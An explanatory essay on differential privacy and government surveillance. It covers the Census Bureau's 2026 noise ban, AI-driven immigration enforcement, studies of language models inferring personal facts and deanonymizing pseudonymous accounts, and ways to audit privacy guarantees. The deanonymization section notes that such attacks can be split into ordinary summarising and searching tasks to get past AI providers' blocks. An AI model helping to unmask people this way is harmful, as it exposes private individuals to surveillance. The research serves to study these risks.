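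Under one clause, the policy must not be read to conflict with any constitutional provision, statute or regulation, so Title 13, the census confidentiality law, still binds the Bureau. The Bureau can usually obey both the policy and Title 13 by publishing less. A conflict is more likely over electoral districts, because another law entitles the states to detailed population figures.

The order defines noise infusion as adding random values to entries in a dataset, which leaves it unclear whether record swapping counts. The Bureau decided that record swapping and most synthetic data do count. According to Jarosz and colleagues, the Bureau still permits random subsampling and probabilistic rounding, which also rely on chance. Its researchers may use noise in working papers if they add a disclaimer.

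The Bureau's agreements with 12 states that supply employment records also require noise in the resulting statistics, and the Bureau will keep adding it until those agreements change.

### The Department's reasons

The order gives little explanation beyond the aim of accurate and objective information. Commerce spokesperson Kristen Eichamer says that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" undermined confidence in the Department's statistics, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, an NPR report. NPR asked her for examples and got no reply.

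The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, published in August, also cites concerns that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. At a conference of statisticians that month, the Bureau's acting director, George Cook, and his deputy Michael Lachanski added that noise is difficult to explain to users. They said that an agency must trade off detail, accuracy and confidentiality, that the balance is a policy choice, and that accuracy now comes first. Jarosz and colleagues report that the two officials supported their position with anecdotes instead of research.

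The argument for coarsening counts into ranges is reasonable. If the Bureau counts 27 people on a block and reports "20 to 29", the statement is true and easy to understand. A noisy figure of 31 is wrong, even if the Bureau says how far off it is likely to be. A court or town council might prefer the range. But statisticians at the conference objected that although putting accuracy first is a policy decision, banning a method is a technical one.

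Some critics suspect a political motive. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that right-wing groups, including some associated with White House budget director Russell Vought and presidential adviser Stephen Miller, had long opposed these privacy methods. Bureau officials denied any political aim.

In 2025, America First Legal, a law group that Miller co-founded, had sued over the 2020 system and asked for new census results. According to NPR, a three-judge court ruled that the group had sued too late. The group refiled, and in June 2026 its case was still challenging a different statistical technique. Removing the noise could not have changed any state's number of House seats, because the state totals contained none.

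That lawsuit could have weakened privacy more directly than the June order. If the Bureau had been forced to publish exact 2020 tables alongside the noisy ones, the noise would no longer have protected anyone. The June order applies only to new products and leaves the published 2020 figures unchanged.

### The critics' case

John Abowd, who led the Census Bureau's adoption of differential privacy, told NPR that coarsening is "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically". He expects most political mapmakers to find the resulting figures unusable.

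Desfontaines predicts in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that future releases will be either useless compared with past ones or very unsafe. He argues that the Bureau chose differential privacy for 2020 because it kept the data more useful than any other method that stopped the reconstruction attack. The Bureau's tests of heavy swapping and suppression support this claim. His prediction is too sweeping for state and national figures, which need little protection, but it is plausible for tables about single blocks.

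Even some critics of the 2020 methods are deeply concerned about the order, according to *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), a briefing by the Association of Public Data Users. Demographers who disliked the noise wanted better figures for small places, but the order is likely to give them fewer figures.

In September, The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, wrote to the Secretary of Commerce, blaming the order for delaying a major survey. The signatories included the American Statistical Association, the Population Association of America and IPUMS, the data project founded by Steven Ruggles, a leading opponent of the 2020 noise. They asked the Department to resolve the delay but did not ask it to withdraw the order. Brookings reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has separately questioned whether the Department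 had enough technical evidence and consulted enough experts.

### When rounding is less accurate than noise

APDU also disputes that coarsening makes data more accurate. Suppose each of a county's 100 villages has four members of a small tribe. The Bureau could round each village's count to the nearest 10, or round it at random, so that a 4 becomes 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. It could also publish only the county total, or add Laplace noise at ε = 1 to each village's count. Because each person lives in only one village, the total ε for all 100 noisy counts would still be 1.

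The table shows the figures a reader would get for one village, an electoral district of 50 villages and the whole county. The reader has to add up the villages to get the district and county figures, except where the Bureau publishes only the county total. The ranges cover about 95% of outcomes.

| Method | One village (true count 4) | District (200) | County (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rounding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
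| Random rounding | 0 or 10 | 130 to 270 | 300 to 500 |
| County total only | No figure | No figure | 400 |
| Laplace noise, ε = 1 | 1 to 7 | 180 to 220 | 372 to 428 |

Ordinary rounding makes the tribe disappear because every error goes in the same direction. The errors would partly cancel if the villages' counts varied more. The comparison also depends on ε. At ε = 0.1, the noise in each village's count would typically be about 14, while rounding to the nearest 10 is never off by more than 5.

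Neither kind of rounding provides a formal guarantee. Under ordinary rounding, 4 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 10, so a neighbour who knows of four members and suspects a fifth can check the table to find out. Under random rounding, a village with no members always shows 0, so a published 10 reveals that at least one member lives there. Random rounding also alters figures by chance, so permitting it is hard to reconcile with the argument that chance alterations undermine trust.

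An agency that suppresses one figure must often suppress others too, because readers could otherwise calculate the missing value from the totals (Quinterno, 2026, *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*). Small places will lose the most data. In North Carolina, where Quinterno coordinates the state's data centre, 59% of towns and cities have no more than 2,500 residents.

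### Effects by December 2026

The first visible effect was on the American Community Survey, which asks a sample of households each year about topics such as income, education and health insurance. On 4 August the Bureau postponed the 2025 results without setting a new date, because it had to work out how to comply with the order. It published them on 29 October, about seven weeks later than usual.

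That release did not show the losses critics had feared. *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), by the Connecticut data organisation CTData, compared a sample of tables containing small numbers with those of the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence that less data was available. But most of these tables cover only areas with at least 65,000 residents, where coarsening matters least.

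The survey's five-year estimates, which cover places of every size, will be a better test. They normally appear in December, but on 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards a release in January 2027. These figures will show only part of the effect, because four of the five years of data still have the old protection. The first five-year release without any noise will be for 2029.

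The order has also disrupted plans for the 2030 census, which assumed that the Bureau would use noise. The Bureau now intends to publish trial data in mid-2027. According to Jarosz and colleagues, the data will include simulated census records so that outsiders can compare protected figures with unprotected ones. Officials also warned that the last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980. It had less detail on race, no count of voting-age residents, and block-level figures for only some areas. A new president could revoke the order before the 2030 census, but the Bureau would then have to change its plans again at a late stage.

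### Privacy as a reason to ask less

On 10 September the Bureau proposed new rules for the 2030 census. They would remove the questions about race and ethnicity, which every census since 1790 has included in some form, and bar questions about sexual orientation. They would also exclude unauthorised immigrants and many other non-citizens from the count that decides House seats.

Jarosz and colleagues report that leaked planning documents cited the noise ban as a reason to drop the demographic questions. The reasoning was presumably that detailed tables by race can expose people who differ from their neighbours, and that without noise, the Bureau's main way to protect them, it was safer not to collect the data. The Department would thus have removed a privacy method and then used the resulting risk as an argument for collecting less.

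The published proposal puts other reasons before privacy. The summary in the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues that the count should be "colorblind" and mentions efficiency. PAA and APC (2026), two associations of population researchers, say in their comment that the proposal gives the burden on respondents as a major reason. The evidence that officials used privacy to justify dropping the questions therefore comes mainly from the leaked draft.

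Not asking a question protects people better than adding any amount of noise to their answers. But removing the race questions from the census would give people little secrecy, because the American Community Survey would still ask about race, as Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026) notes. Anyone trying to show that an electoral map dilutes minority votes would lose the only complete count of people by race.

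The census might also begin to collect more dangerous information, such as each person's immigration status. House Oversight Democrats (2026) say the administration is considering a question about it, and their letter of 30 October demands that the Bureau withdraw the proposal. The answers would be confidential under Title 13, but the government would then hold a list of non-citizens with their addresses.

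### Promises that did not hold

The June order ended a formal guarantee on what the Bureau publishes. It did not repeal Title 13 or give the police access to anyone's census form. Cook said the Bureau still reads Title 13 as forbidding it to publish anything that could be used to reidentify people, including by reconstruction. Where the Bureau now publishes nothing, residents may even be safer than they were when it published noisy tables. But the public has lost a limit that outsiders could calculate for themselves, and officials will now judge the risk of each product individually.

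In two earlier cases, a government opened individual records that people had supplied under a promise. The table compares these cases with the 2026 order.

| Case | What the government had promised | Legal act that ended the promise | What officials could then obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census noise, 2026 | A formal guarantee on published tables | A departmental order | No additional records |
| Census answers, 1942 | Confidentiality under a statute | A later statute | Any person's census record, for war purposes |
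| TraceTogether, 2021 | Ministers' word that the data was only for contact tracing | None, since an existing law already allowed access | Contact records, for criminal investigations |

The law that governed the 1940 census allowed the Census Bureau to use people's answers only for statistics. Early in 1942 the Bureau supplied the army with counts of Japanese Americans for areas as small as city blocks, which helped the army plan their removal from the West Coast. The counts named nobody, so the Bureau could treat them as ordinary statistics.

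In March 1942 Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which let the Secretary of Commerce, regardless of any other law, give any census record to a federal agency whose head requested it in writing for use in the war. The historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer found that in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Treasury, which then ran the Secret Service, the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The provision lapsed in 1947.

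Differential privacy would have made little difference in either instance. If 60 Japanese Americans lived on a block, a noisy count at ε = 0.1 would typically have been off by about 14, and the army would still have known where to go. The list of 79 names came from the raw records, which the guarantee does not cover.

Singapore's government made a weaker kind of promise. In March 2020 it launched TraceTogether, an app that used Bluetooth to record which phones had been close to each other, so that health officials could trace people exposed to Covid-19. In June, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the country's digital services, said the data was purely for contact tracing. By January 2021 nearly four in five residents had the app or a small device that did the same job.

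That month another minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data under the Criminal Procedure Code, which lets them demand information for investigations. They had already tried to do so in a murder case. Balakrishnan admitted that he had not thought of the code when he gave his assurance. The government did not need to change the law to give the police access, because his assurance had never limited their legal powers.

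After a public outcry, parliament passed an act in February 2021 that restricted police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. The act gave people a legal protection they had lacked, but a narrower one than the minister had promised.

A surveillance agency that adopted a privacy budget by internal order could abandon it as easily as the Department of Commerce did. Unlike the Department, the agency might not be bound by a confidentiality statute, and its officers would already hold the raw records. Some designs depend less on a government keeping its promise. In the contact-tracing system that Apple and Google built in 2020, each phone itself checked whether it had been near an infected person's phone, so health officials received no central list of contacts that the police could later demand.

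## What AI can learn from data that no guarantee covers

A government could honour every formal privacy guarantee it has given and still watch people closely, because each guarantee covers one algorithm run on one dataset. The Census Bureau's guarantee for 2020 limits what its tables reveal about people's census forms. It does not cover tax returns, street cameras or the location records that companies collect from phone apps.

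Suppose an official thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain man attends a certain mosque. Phone records from a data broker then raise that estimate to 95%. A noisy visitor count that includes the man, released with a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 0.1, could raise it further to at most 95.5%. The guarantee on the count holds, but the man has already lost most of his privacy through the phone records, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

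### Faces, files and phones

Officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports people, carry a face-recognition app called Mobile Fortify. When an officer points a phone at someone in the street, the app searches government databases and returns the person's biographical details and any deportation order. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reports that ICE plans to give a second app, which would search hundreds of millions of images, to potentially more than a thousand local police agencies. Mobile Fortify has made mistakes, including misidentifying one woman twice, and officers have used it on American citizens. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union says the new system would keep people's data for 15 years.

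False matches become more likely as the database grows. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 10 million comparisons. With a watchlist of 10,000 faces, about one search in 1,000 would produce a false match. With 200 million images, an average search would falsely match about 20 strangers, and the officer may see the one who looks most similar.

ICE has also gained access to records that people gave to other parts of the government. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another. In April the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to give ICE taxpayers' addresses. ICE asked about some 1.28 million people, and the IRS found matches for about 47,000. In July the agency that runs Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, agreed to let ICE look up the programme's 79 million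 members. Federal judges restricted both arrangements later that year.

ICE is now connecting its own systems. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* that the agency uses 12 AI applications and has software that links the records of its investigators, its deportation officers and other agencies. It also plans to spend more than $100 million on a network of analysts who would answer identity queries from field offices, according to Kimery's *ICE builds nationwide ERO intelligence layer around biometric targeting operations* (2026).

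These systems can cover people whom ICE has no plan to deport. ICE wants an AI system that would combine voice recognition, video and detention records, and identify the outside callers who speak to detainees (Kimery, 2026, *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers*). Court records from a Maine lawsuit over observers of ICE operations show how ICE's data on a person can be used in border screening, according to Kimery's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (2026).

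Agencies can buy some kinds of data. In 2025 ICE paid for a tool from Penlink that draws on location records from hundreds of millions of phones. Such records usually carry an advertising number instead of a name, but Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed in 2013 that four places and times were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. Advisers to the Director of National Intelligence warned in a report declassified in 2023 that commercial data could identify everyone who attended a protest. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE contract reveals nationwide architecture behind HSI’s National Tracking Program* that ICE also does its own location tracking, through a little-known programme that manages it centrally for the whole country.

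Nearly all state AI surveillance systems exist to return facts about particular people. No differentially private algorithm with a small ε can do that reliably, so the guarantee could cover only the systems' by-products, such as a monthly total of face searches.

### Britain and China

British police forces use live face recognition to check everyone who walks past a camera against a watchlist. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned about three million faces. The system raised about 2,000 alerts, of which the force counted 10 as false. Its policy is to immediately delete the facial data of people who do not match. McConvey (2026) reports in *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* that the immigration service has set rules for its own deployments, covering watchlists, cooperation with the police and minimum accuracy.

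The deletion policy gives passers-by nearly the same protection as the intersection warrants of Segal and colleagues would, since the police keep no information about people who do not match. But the police enforce the policy themselves. With split keys, a second body would have to agree before anyone could keep or read the data about those people.

China's government promotes "privacy computing", which covers secure computation and related methods, under the slogan that data should be "usable but not visible". However, Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crime. The agencies must go through an approval procedure, but the article does not oblige them to accept an encrypted or noisy answer.

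Police systems in China also work from raw records of named people. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that police in Xinjiang used and found that it connected to a platform that gathers data on people's movements, phones, vehicles and electricity use, and picks out individuals for investigation. Privacy computing restricts what one data holder learns from another, so it offers no protection once a single platform holds all the data.

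### Personal facts from ordinary writing

Before language models, a government that held millions of messages or forum posts needed people to read them. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could do the reading. They took 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and recorded what they could work out about each writer's age, sex, location, income and four other characteristics. They then gave the comments to nine models.

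The best model, GPT-4, agreed with the human readers on 85.5% of the facts. It did best on sex (98%) and worst on income (63%), with location at 86%. The researchers estimated that GPT-4 cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took a 240th of the time. After the researchers ran the comments through commercial software that removes names, places and other identifying words, GPT-4 still inferred 55% of the locations, often from local slang or passing references.

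These scores measure the model's agreement with human readers, who did not know the writers and may have been wrong about some of them. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that a model can replace a careful reader than it does about how often either is right.

### Names behind pseudonyms

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could go beyond guessing that a writer is, say, a nurse in Leeds and work out who she is. They mostly used people who had openly linked two of their accounts, so the right answers were known. They removed the names and links, then asked the models to match the accounts. In other tests they split one person's posts into two artificial accounts. The models could decline to answer when unsure.

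| Test | Size | People correctly identified | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of the forum Hacker News, by searching the web | 338 people | 67% | 10% |
| Scientists in partly redacted interviews, by searching the web | 33 people | 27% | 18% |
| Professional profiles on LinkedIn, matched to Hacker News accounts | 987 profiles, 89,000 accounts | 45% | 1% |
| Reddit users' earlier and later posts | 5,000 people, 10,000 candidates | About a third | 1% |
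| Film fans in different Reddit communities | 9,781 people | 2.8% | 1% |

For comparison, an older statistical method, once used to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, identified 0.1% of people in the third test. The researchers checked the interview results by hand but could not fully confirm them.

People who wrote more were easier to find. When the researchers allowed 10% of answers to be wrong in the film test, the success rate was 3% for people with one film in common between their two accounts and 48% for those with ten or more. A larger pool of candidate accounts gave only modest protection. In the LinkedIn test, at the same error rate, success fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. A rough extension of the trend gives about 45% for a million.

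The success rates would probably be lower for people who hide their identity carefully, because the study tested people who link their accounts in public and have less reason to be careful. But more capable models have appeared since the study and might raise the rates. The web searches cost between $1 and $4 a person, so examining a million accounts would cost at most $4 million, about 4% of what ICE plans to spend on its analyst network.

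A government would find it harder to screen a huge number of accounts for a few people. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one account in 10,000 has a match, a simpler version of their method would still find about 9% of the matches, with 10% of its answers wrong. In a million accounts with 100 real matches, it would produce about 9 correct names and one false one.

The test was too small to establish such a low error rate. It included only 5,000 accounts without a match, and the estimate is possible only if the method gave none of them a wrong name. Even then, the true error rate could be as high as about 6 in 10,000. At that rate, a search of a million accounts would produce about 600 false names alongside the 9 correct ones, and police who acted on the list would mostly be investigating the wrong people.

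Lermen and colleagues say differential privacy does not account for attacks like theirs. That is true of the data they used, because forum users publish their exact words and no differentially private algorithm processes them first. But a guarantee on an agency's published statistics still holds when an attacker uses a language model. The researchers also doubt that AI companies could block this use of their models, because the attack can be split into ordinary tasks such as summarising and searching.

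### Private training and private use

An agency might answer that it will train its AI with differential privacy. Staab and colleagues note that a model can leak memorised text only from its training data but can draw inferences from anything a user gives it. Private training addresses the leak and leaves the inferences alone. A face-recognition system makes the difference easy to see, because it uses three separate collections of photographs:

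| Photographs | Whom they show | Does private training protect them? |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | People whose pictures taught the software to compare faces | Yes |
| Gallery | People whose names the agency can attach to a face | No |
| Street photograph | The person an officer wants to identify | No |

During training, the software learns to turn a photograph into a list of numbers, with lists for two pictures of the same person more alike than lists for pictures of different people. To make the training differentially private, engineers limit how much any one picture can change the model at each step and add random noise to the combined changes. The finished model depends very little on whether Jessie's pictures were in the training set, so her face is very hard to recover from it.

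To identify someone, the agency runs the finished model on the street photograph and looks in the gallery for the list of numbers closest to the model's output. If the gallery contains Jessie's passport photograph, the system can name her even if her pictures weren't in the training set, because it learned from other people's pictures how to tell faces apart.

The guarantee still holds after the search, because later computation cannot weaken it. The result reveals almost nothing about whether Jessie was in the training set, but it may reveal that she was outside a clinic at noon.

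Yew and colleagues point out that private training can sometimes help a model learn, because a model that relies less on individual examples may work better on people it has never seen. But the noise added in training usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and more for some people than for others. In 2019 Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found that private training widened the gap in accuracy between white and Black faces in a system that classified people by sex. If the same happened in face search, the people with the least protection from wrongful stops could be wrongly stopped more often.

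Engineers could instead apply the guarantee to the gallery, but the search would fail for the same reason as a differentially private search for suspects. Suppose the system names Jessie one time in a million when the gallery contains somebody else's photograph in place of hers. At ε = 1, it can name her at most 2.7 times in a million when the gallery contains hers.

A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a face-recognition system as "trained with differential privacy at ε = 1" and sell it to the police for use on crowds. A buyer would have to ask which photographs the claim covered to know what it meant for people in the street.

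### What Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed about

In early 2026, a dispute over a military contract with the US Defense Department revealed what Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, thought its models could do with such data. Anthropic had barred the department from using Claude for "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. This chronology comes from a later court opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

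Anthropic refused on 26 February, and Amodei (2026) gave its reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Amodei argued that powerful AI could assemble these records, which may be harmless individually, into a complete picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. Where such surveillance was legal, he thought the law had not caught up with the technology. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

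The Department said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which its spokesman Sean Parnell called illegal. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic* that emails made public through one of the lawsuits show Amodei holding to his two exclusions while the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses". The two positions differ a great deal in practice, but only if the law allows something Amodei feared, such as an agency buying data on millions of Americans and having an AI model analyse it. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Department and amended it in March to rule out deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased personal data.

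The dispute is good evidence that a leading developer considered this kind of surveillance feasible, or close to it, and took the prospect seriously enough to risk losing a major customer. It is weak evidence of what the Department intended, since officials may object to a supplier's veto without planning to do what it forbids. In his later opinion in the Department's favour, Judge Gregory Katsas relied on a concern of that kind, finding it reasonable for the Department to worry that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

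President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic, and in March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Two courts have since ruled differently, under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the wider blacklisting but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate order excluding Claude from the Pentagon's systems.

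Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

Anthropic's contract term worked something like a second key, because it let an outside body refuse a use that the government wanted. But a supplier controls only its own model. Judge Lin's ruling protects a company from punishment for refusing, and it still allows the government to use another supplier. Lermen and colleagues ran their experiments using only models that anyone can pay to use.

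### Why official records still matter

Limits on official datasets can still matter even though so much data lies outside any guarantee, because official records are the most complete ones a state has and it collects them under compulsion. People can leave their phones at home and write nothing online, but the law can punish them for failing to file a tax return or answer the census.

AI surveillance also depends on official records more than its capabilities suggest. A face-recognition model can't identify anyone without a gallery of labelled photos, and the largest galleries come from passports, visas and border checks. Lermen and colleagues' matching method can identify an account's owner only if that person is among the candidates. A population register would cover everyone, not only the people who chose to join LinkedIn.

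Commercial data is also often wrong or out of date, as the Census Bureau found with the files it bought for its attack on the 2010 tables. ICE presumably asked the IRS for addresses because it could not find reliable ones elsewhere.

Much of this supports controlling who may open the records, which differential privacy does not do. But when an agency keeps its files closed, a guarantee on its statistics prevents other agencies from using those statistics to fill gaps in the data they have bought or collected.

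The guarantee is most valuable to people about whom little other data exists. Suppose a woman carries no phone, posts nothing online and appears in no data broker's files, and an official thinks there is a 1% chance that she belongs to a certain religious minority. A table at ε = 0.1 could raise that estimate to no more than 1.1%, however good the official's AI is.

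## Whether courts, legislatures and auditors can enforce a numerical limit

A table at ε = 0.1 would reveal almost nothing about the woman with no phone, but only if the agency really used that value, which she cannot check. A law could require the agency to use it, but someone outside the agency would need the ability to detect a breach and the power to act on it.

### Checking a claimed guarantee

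Differential privacy is a property of an algorithm, so nobody can confirm it by looking at one published figure. Suppose the police report that 31 people entered a building when the true number was 27. The difference of 4 could come from a proper random draw, a programmer who used a tenth of the required noise, or an official who made the number up, and the published figure would be the same in each case.

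An auditor with access to the true counts could usually estimate the scale of the noise to within about 10% from a year of daily figures. That would catch a careless programmer who added the wrong amount of noise, but it would probably miss software that adds the right amount and also makes the figure even whenever a certain journalist is in the building.

Experts can look for such tricks if the agency publishes its source code, as the Census Bureau did. But published code does not prove that the agency ran that version, or ran it on the real records.

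Even honest programmers can make mistakes that break a mathematically sound privacy guarantee. In the 2023 draft of their guidelines for NIST, Near and Darais describe several ways this can happen. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a little noise added to a very large number can be lost in rounding. A query may run more slowly when a certain man is in the data, so an analyst who times it can learn that he is there. An analyst can also write a query that divides by zero only if the man is present, so that an error message reveals his presence.

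A statistical audit looks for such failures by running the algorithm many times on each of two datasets that differ in one person's data. The auditor searches for an outcome that is much more common with one dataset than with the other. Suppose an agency claims an ε of 1, and some outcome occurs in 4,000 of 10,000 runs with Jessie's real record but in only 1,000 of 10,000 runs with another record in its place. The ratio is 4, but the guarantee allows at most about 2.7, so the claim is almost certainly false. A ratio of 2 would be consistent with the claim, but this kind of audit cannot confirm a claim, because a different outcome or pair of datasets might give a ratio above the limit.

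In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) consider these outside tests impractical for complex systems, and add that a failed test does not show where the fault lies. Their method looks inside the program. It runs the program once and records every noisy result, then changes one person's data and runs it again using the noisy results from the first run. Any code that should see only noisy results should behave exactly as before. If it doesn't, raw data has reached that code without noise being added.

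The second run also shows how much one person can change each count. If the programmer assumed 1 and the true figure is 3, the noise is a third of what it should be and the actual ε is three times what the agency claims.

Cebere and colleagues tested 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations, some of them in widely used packages such as Opacus and Diffprivlib. A police force that wrote its own software would probably make at least as many mistakes. To find them, an auditor would need a legal right to run the force's program on test data and inspect its inner workings.

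### Proving that the noise is random

An agency can't publish the noise it added, because anyone could then subtract it. Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, point out that this secrecy lets a dishonest agency falsify a statistic and blame the noise. A police force that had stopped 12 of a town's Roma residents could report that it had stopped two.

Their remedy relies on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A commitment fixes a value without revealing it, and the sender cannot change the value afterwards. The protocol also uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. For a count, it works roughly like this:

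1. The agency tosses a large number of coins in secret. It publishes a commitment to each result and proves that every one is either a 0 or a 1.
2. The agency and an outside verifier jointly produce the same number of public coin tosses, using a method that neither can control alone.
3. Each public coin that lands heads reverses the matching secret coin.
4. The number of heads among the resulting coins, minus the number expected on average, is the noise. The agency publishes the true count plus the noise, and anyone can check this total against the commitments without opening them one by one.

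The noise comes from combining the agency's secret random bits with public ones, so the agency cannot choose it, and the verifier, who never sees the secret bits, cannot work it out.

This method is less accurate than adding Laplace noise. At ε = 0.1 and a δ of one in a million, the formula Biswas and Cormode use requires about 145,000 coins and produces a typical error of about 190, compared with 14 for Laplace noise. (The formula is conservative, so a more careful calculation would require fewer coins.) They also prove that no such scheme can withstand unlimited computing power on both sides, so either the privacy or the assurance that the result was computed honestly has to depend on some problem being too hard to solve.

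Researchers have since extended the idea. In *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026), a user's device and a server draw the randomness together, so the device can prove that it followed the local model. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) uses committed noise in machine learning. *PAC to the Future* (2026), which concerns a different kind of privacy guarantee, identifies the amount of computation such proofs require as an obstacle.

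Cebere and colleagues note that these proofs show only that an agency ran the algorithm it described. If the description contains an error, the proof will still verify. The input may also be false. *Towards Verifiable Differentially-Private Polling* (Munilla Garrido, Babel and Sedlmeir, 2022) suggests using data that already carries a digital signature, such as the age on an electronic identity card. A street camera could presumably sign its footage in a similar way.

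A proof also covers only the release it accompanies. If an officer searches the raw footage for one woman, the agency publishes nothing, so it does not have to provide a proof.

### What the NIST guidelines give an auditor

Near and Darais arrange the parts of a guarantee as a pyramid, in which each level depends on those beneath it. ε and the unit of privacy are at the top. The software's correctness and security are in the middle. The bottom covers who can open the raw data, whom people have to trust, and whether the organisation needed to collect the data.

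The draft warns that the guarantee becomes meaningless if the assumptions about trust are false. A legislature would still be tempted to write only the top of this pyramid into law, because ε is a number. The central model requires people to trust the curator, and that assumption fails from the start when the curator is a police force that the law is meant to restrain.

NIST's guidelines are advice and set no maximum ε. Gary Howarth, a co-author, says in NIST's announcement of the final version that there are "many gray areas" and that organisations must weigh privacy against usefulness each time. The draft describes the guidelines as a first step towards a standard for certifying systems, with several levels of protection and required settings for each. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the guidelines in January 2025, two months before NIST finished them. Cummings and Sarathy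 had earlier judged that work on trust and governance, including audits, was still "in very early stages".

### Secret searches on a public ledger

Searches for named people need a different kind of check. American courts approve many electronic surveillance orders under seal, and often forbid the companies that receive them from telling their customers. In 2017 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Sunoo Park proposed that agencies post cryptographic commitments to their secret records on a public ledger. The agencies would then prove in zero knowledge that the records complied with the rules, even if the rules were secret too.

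In 2018 Jonathan Frankle, Park, Goldwasser and two colleagues designed a system of this kind for the federal courts:

1. A judge who approves an order posts a commitment to it.
2. The agency posts a commitment to the request it sends to a company, and proves that the request is consistent with the order.
3. The company posts a commitment to its response.
4. The courts use secure computation to publish totals, such as the number of orders of a certain type, without revealing any single case.

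Frankle and colleagues found that the system would run efficiently at the scale of the federal judiciary. Once a court unseals a case, anyone can compare the documents with the commitments, so nobody can backdate or alter an order. Until then, the public can see how many steps were recorded and that they are consistent with one another, but not whether a judge was right to approve an order.

The ledger omits any search that nobody records. Companies offer some protection because they can refuse a request that has no matching entry. But an agency such as ICE can search its own databases, or records it has already bought, without any company's cooperation.

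A ledger could in principle also track a privacy budget. Each noisy query would come with a proof that its ε fitted within the remaining budget, so an agency could no longer quietly reset the budget in its own software. This would work only if the agency had no other access to the raw records, which split keys are meant to ensure.

### Search law and bulk data

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, is the main constitutional limit on police surveillance in the United States. Police usually need a warrant to obtain data through a search. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days of a suspect's location records from a phone company was a search.

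In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to two hours of data. After an armed robbery at a credit union in Virginia, police obtained a geofence warrant, which ordered Google to hand over data on phones that had been within 150 metres around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied anonymous records of 19 users. The police chose nine for a closer look, then asked for three names, one of which was Okello Chatrie's. In June 2026 the Court held by six votes to three that this was a search.

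The government had argued that police do not conduct a search when they look at only a few hours of data. The Court refused to set a threshold. Two hours of data can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and police can choose which two hours to take from the full record. In a footnote, Justice Elena Kagan asked how often the limit would reset, and whether an officer under a six-hour limit could take the data from 6 a.m. to noon and then start again at 12:30.

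A privacy budget that refills each day has the same weakness. The Court avoided the problem by setting no threshold, so its reasoning gives little support to a law that would let police learn a small, measured amount about a person without a warrant. A noisy count may not be a search of anybody, since it hardly depends on any one person, but the case did not concern noisy counts.

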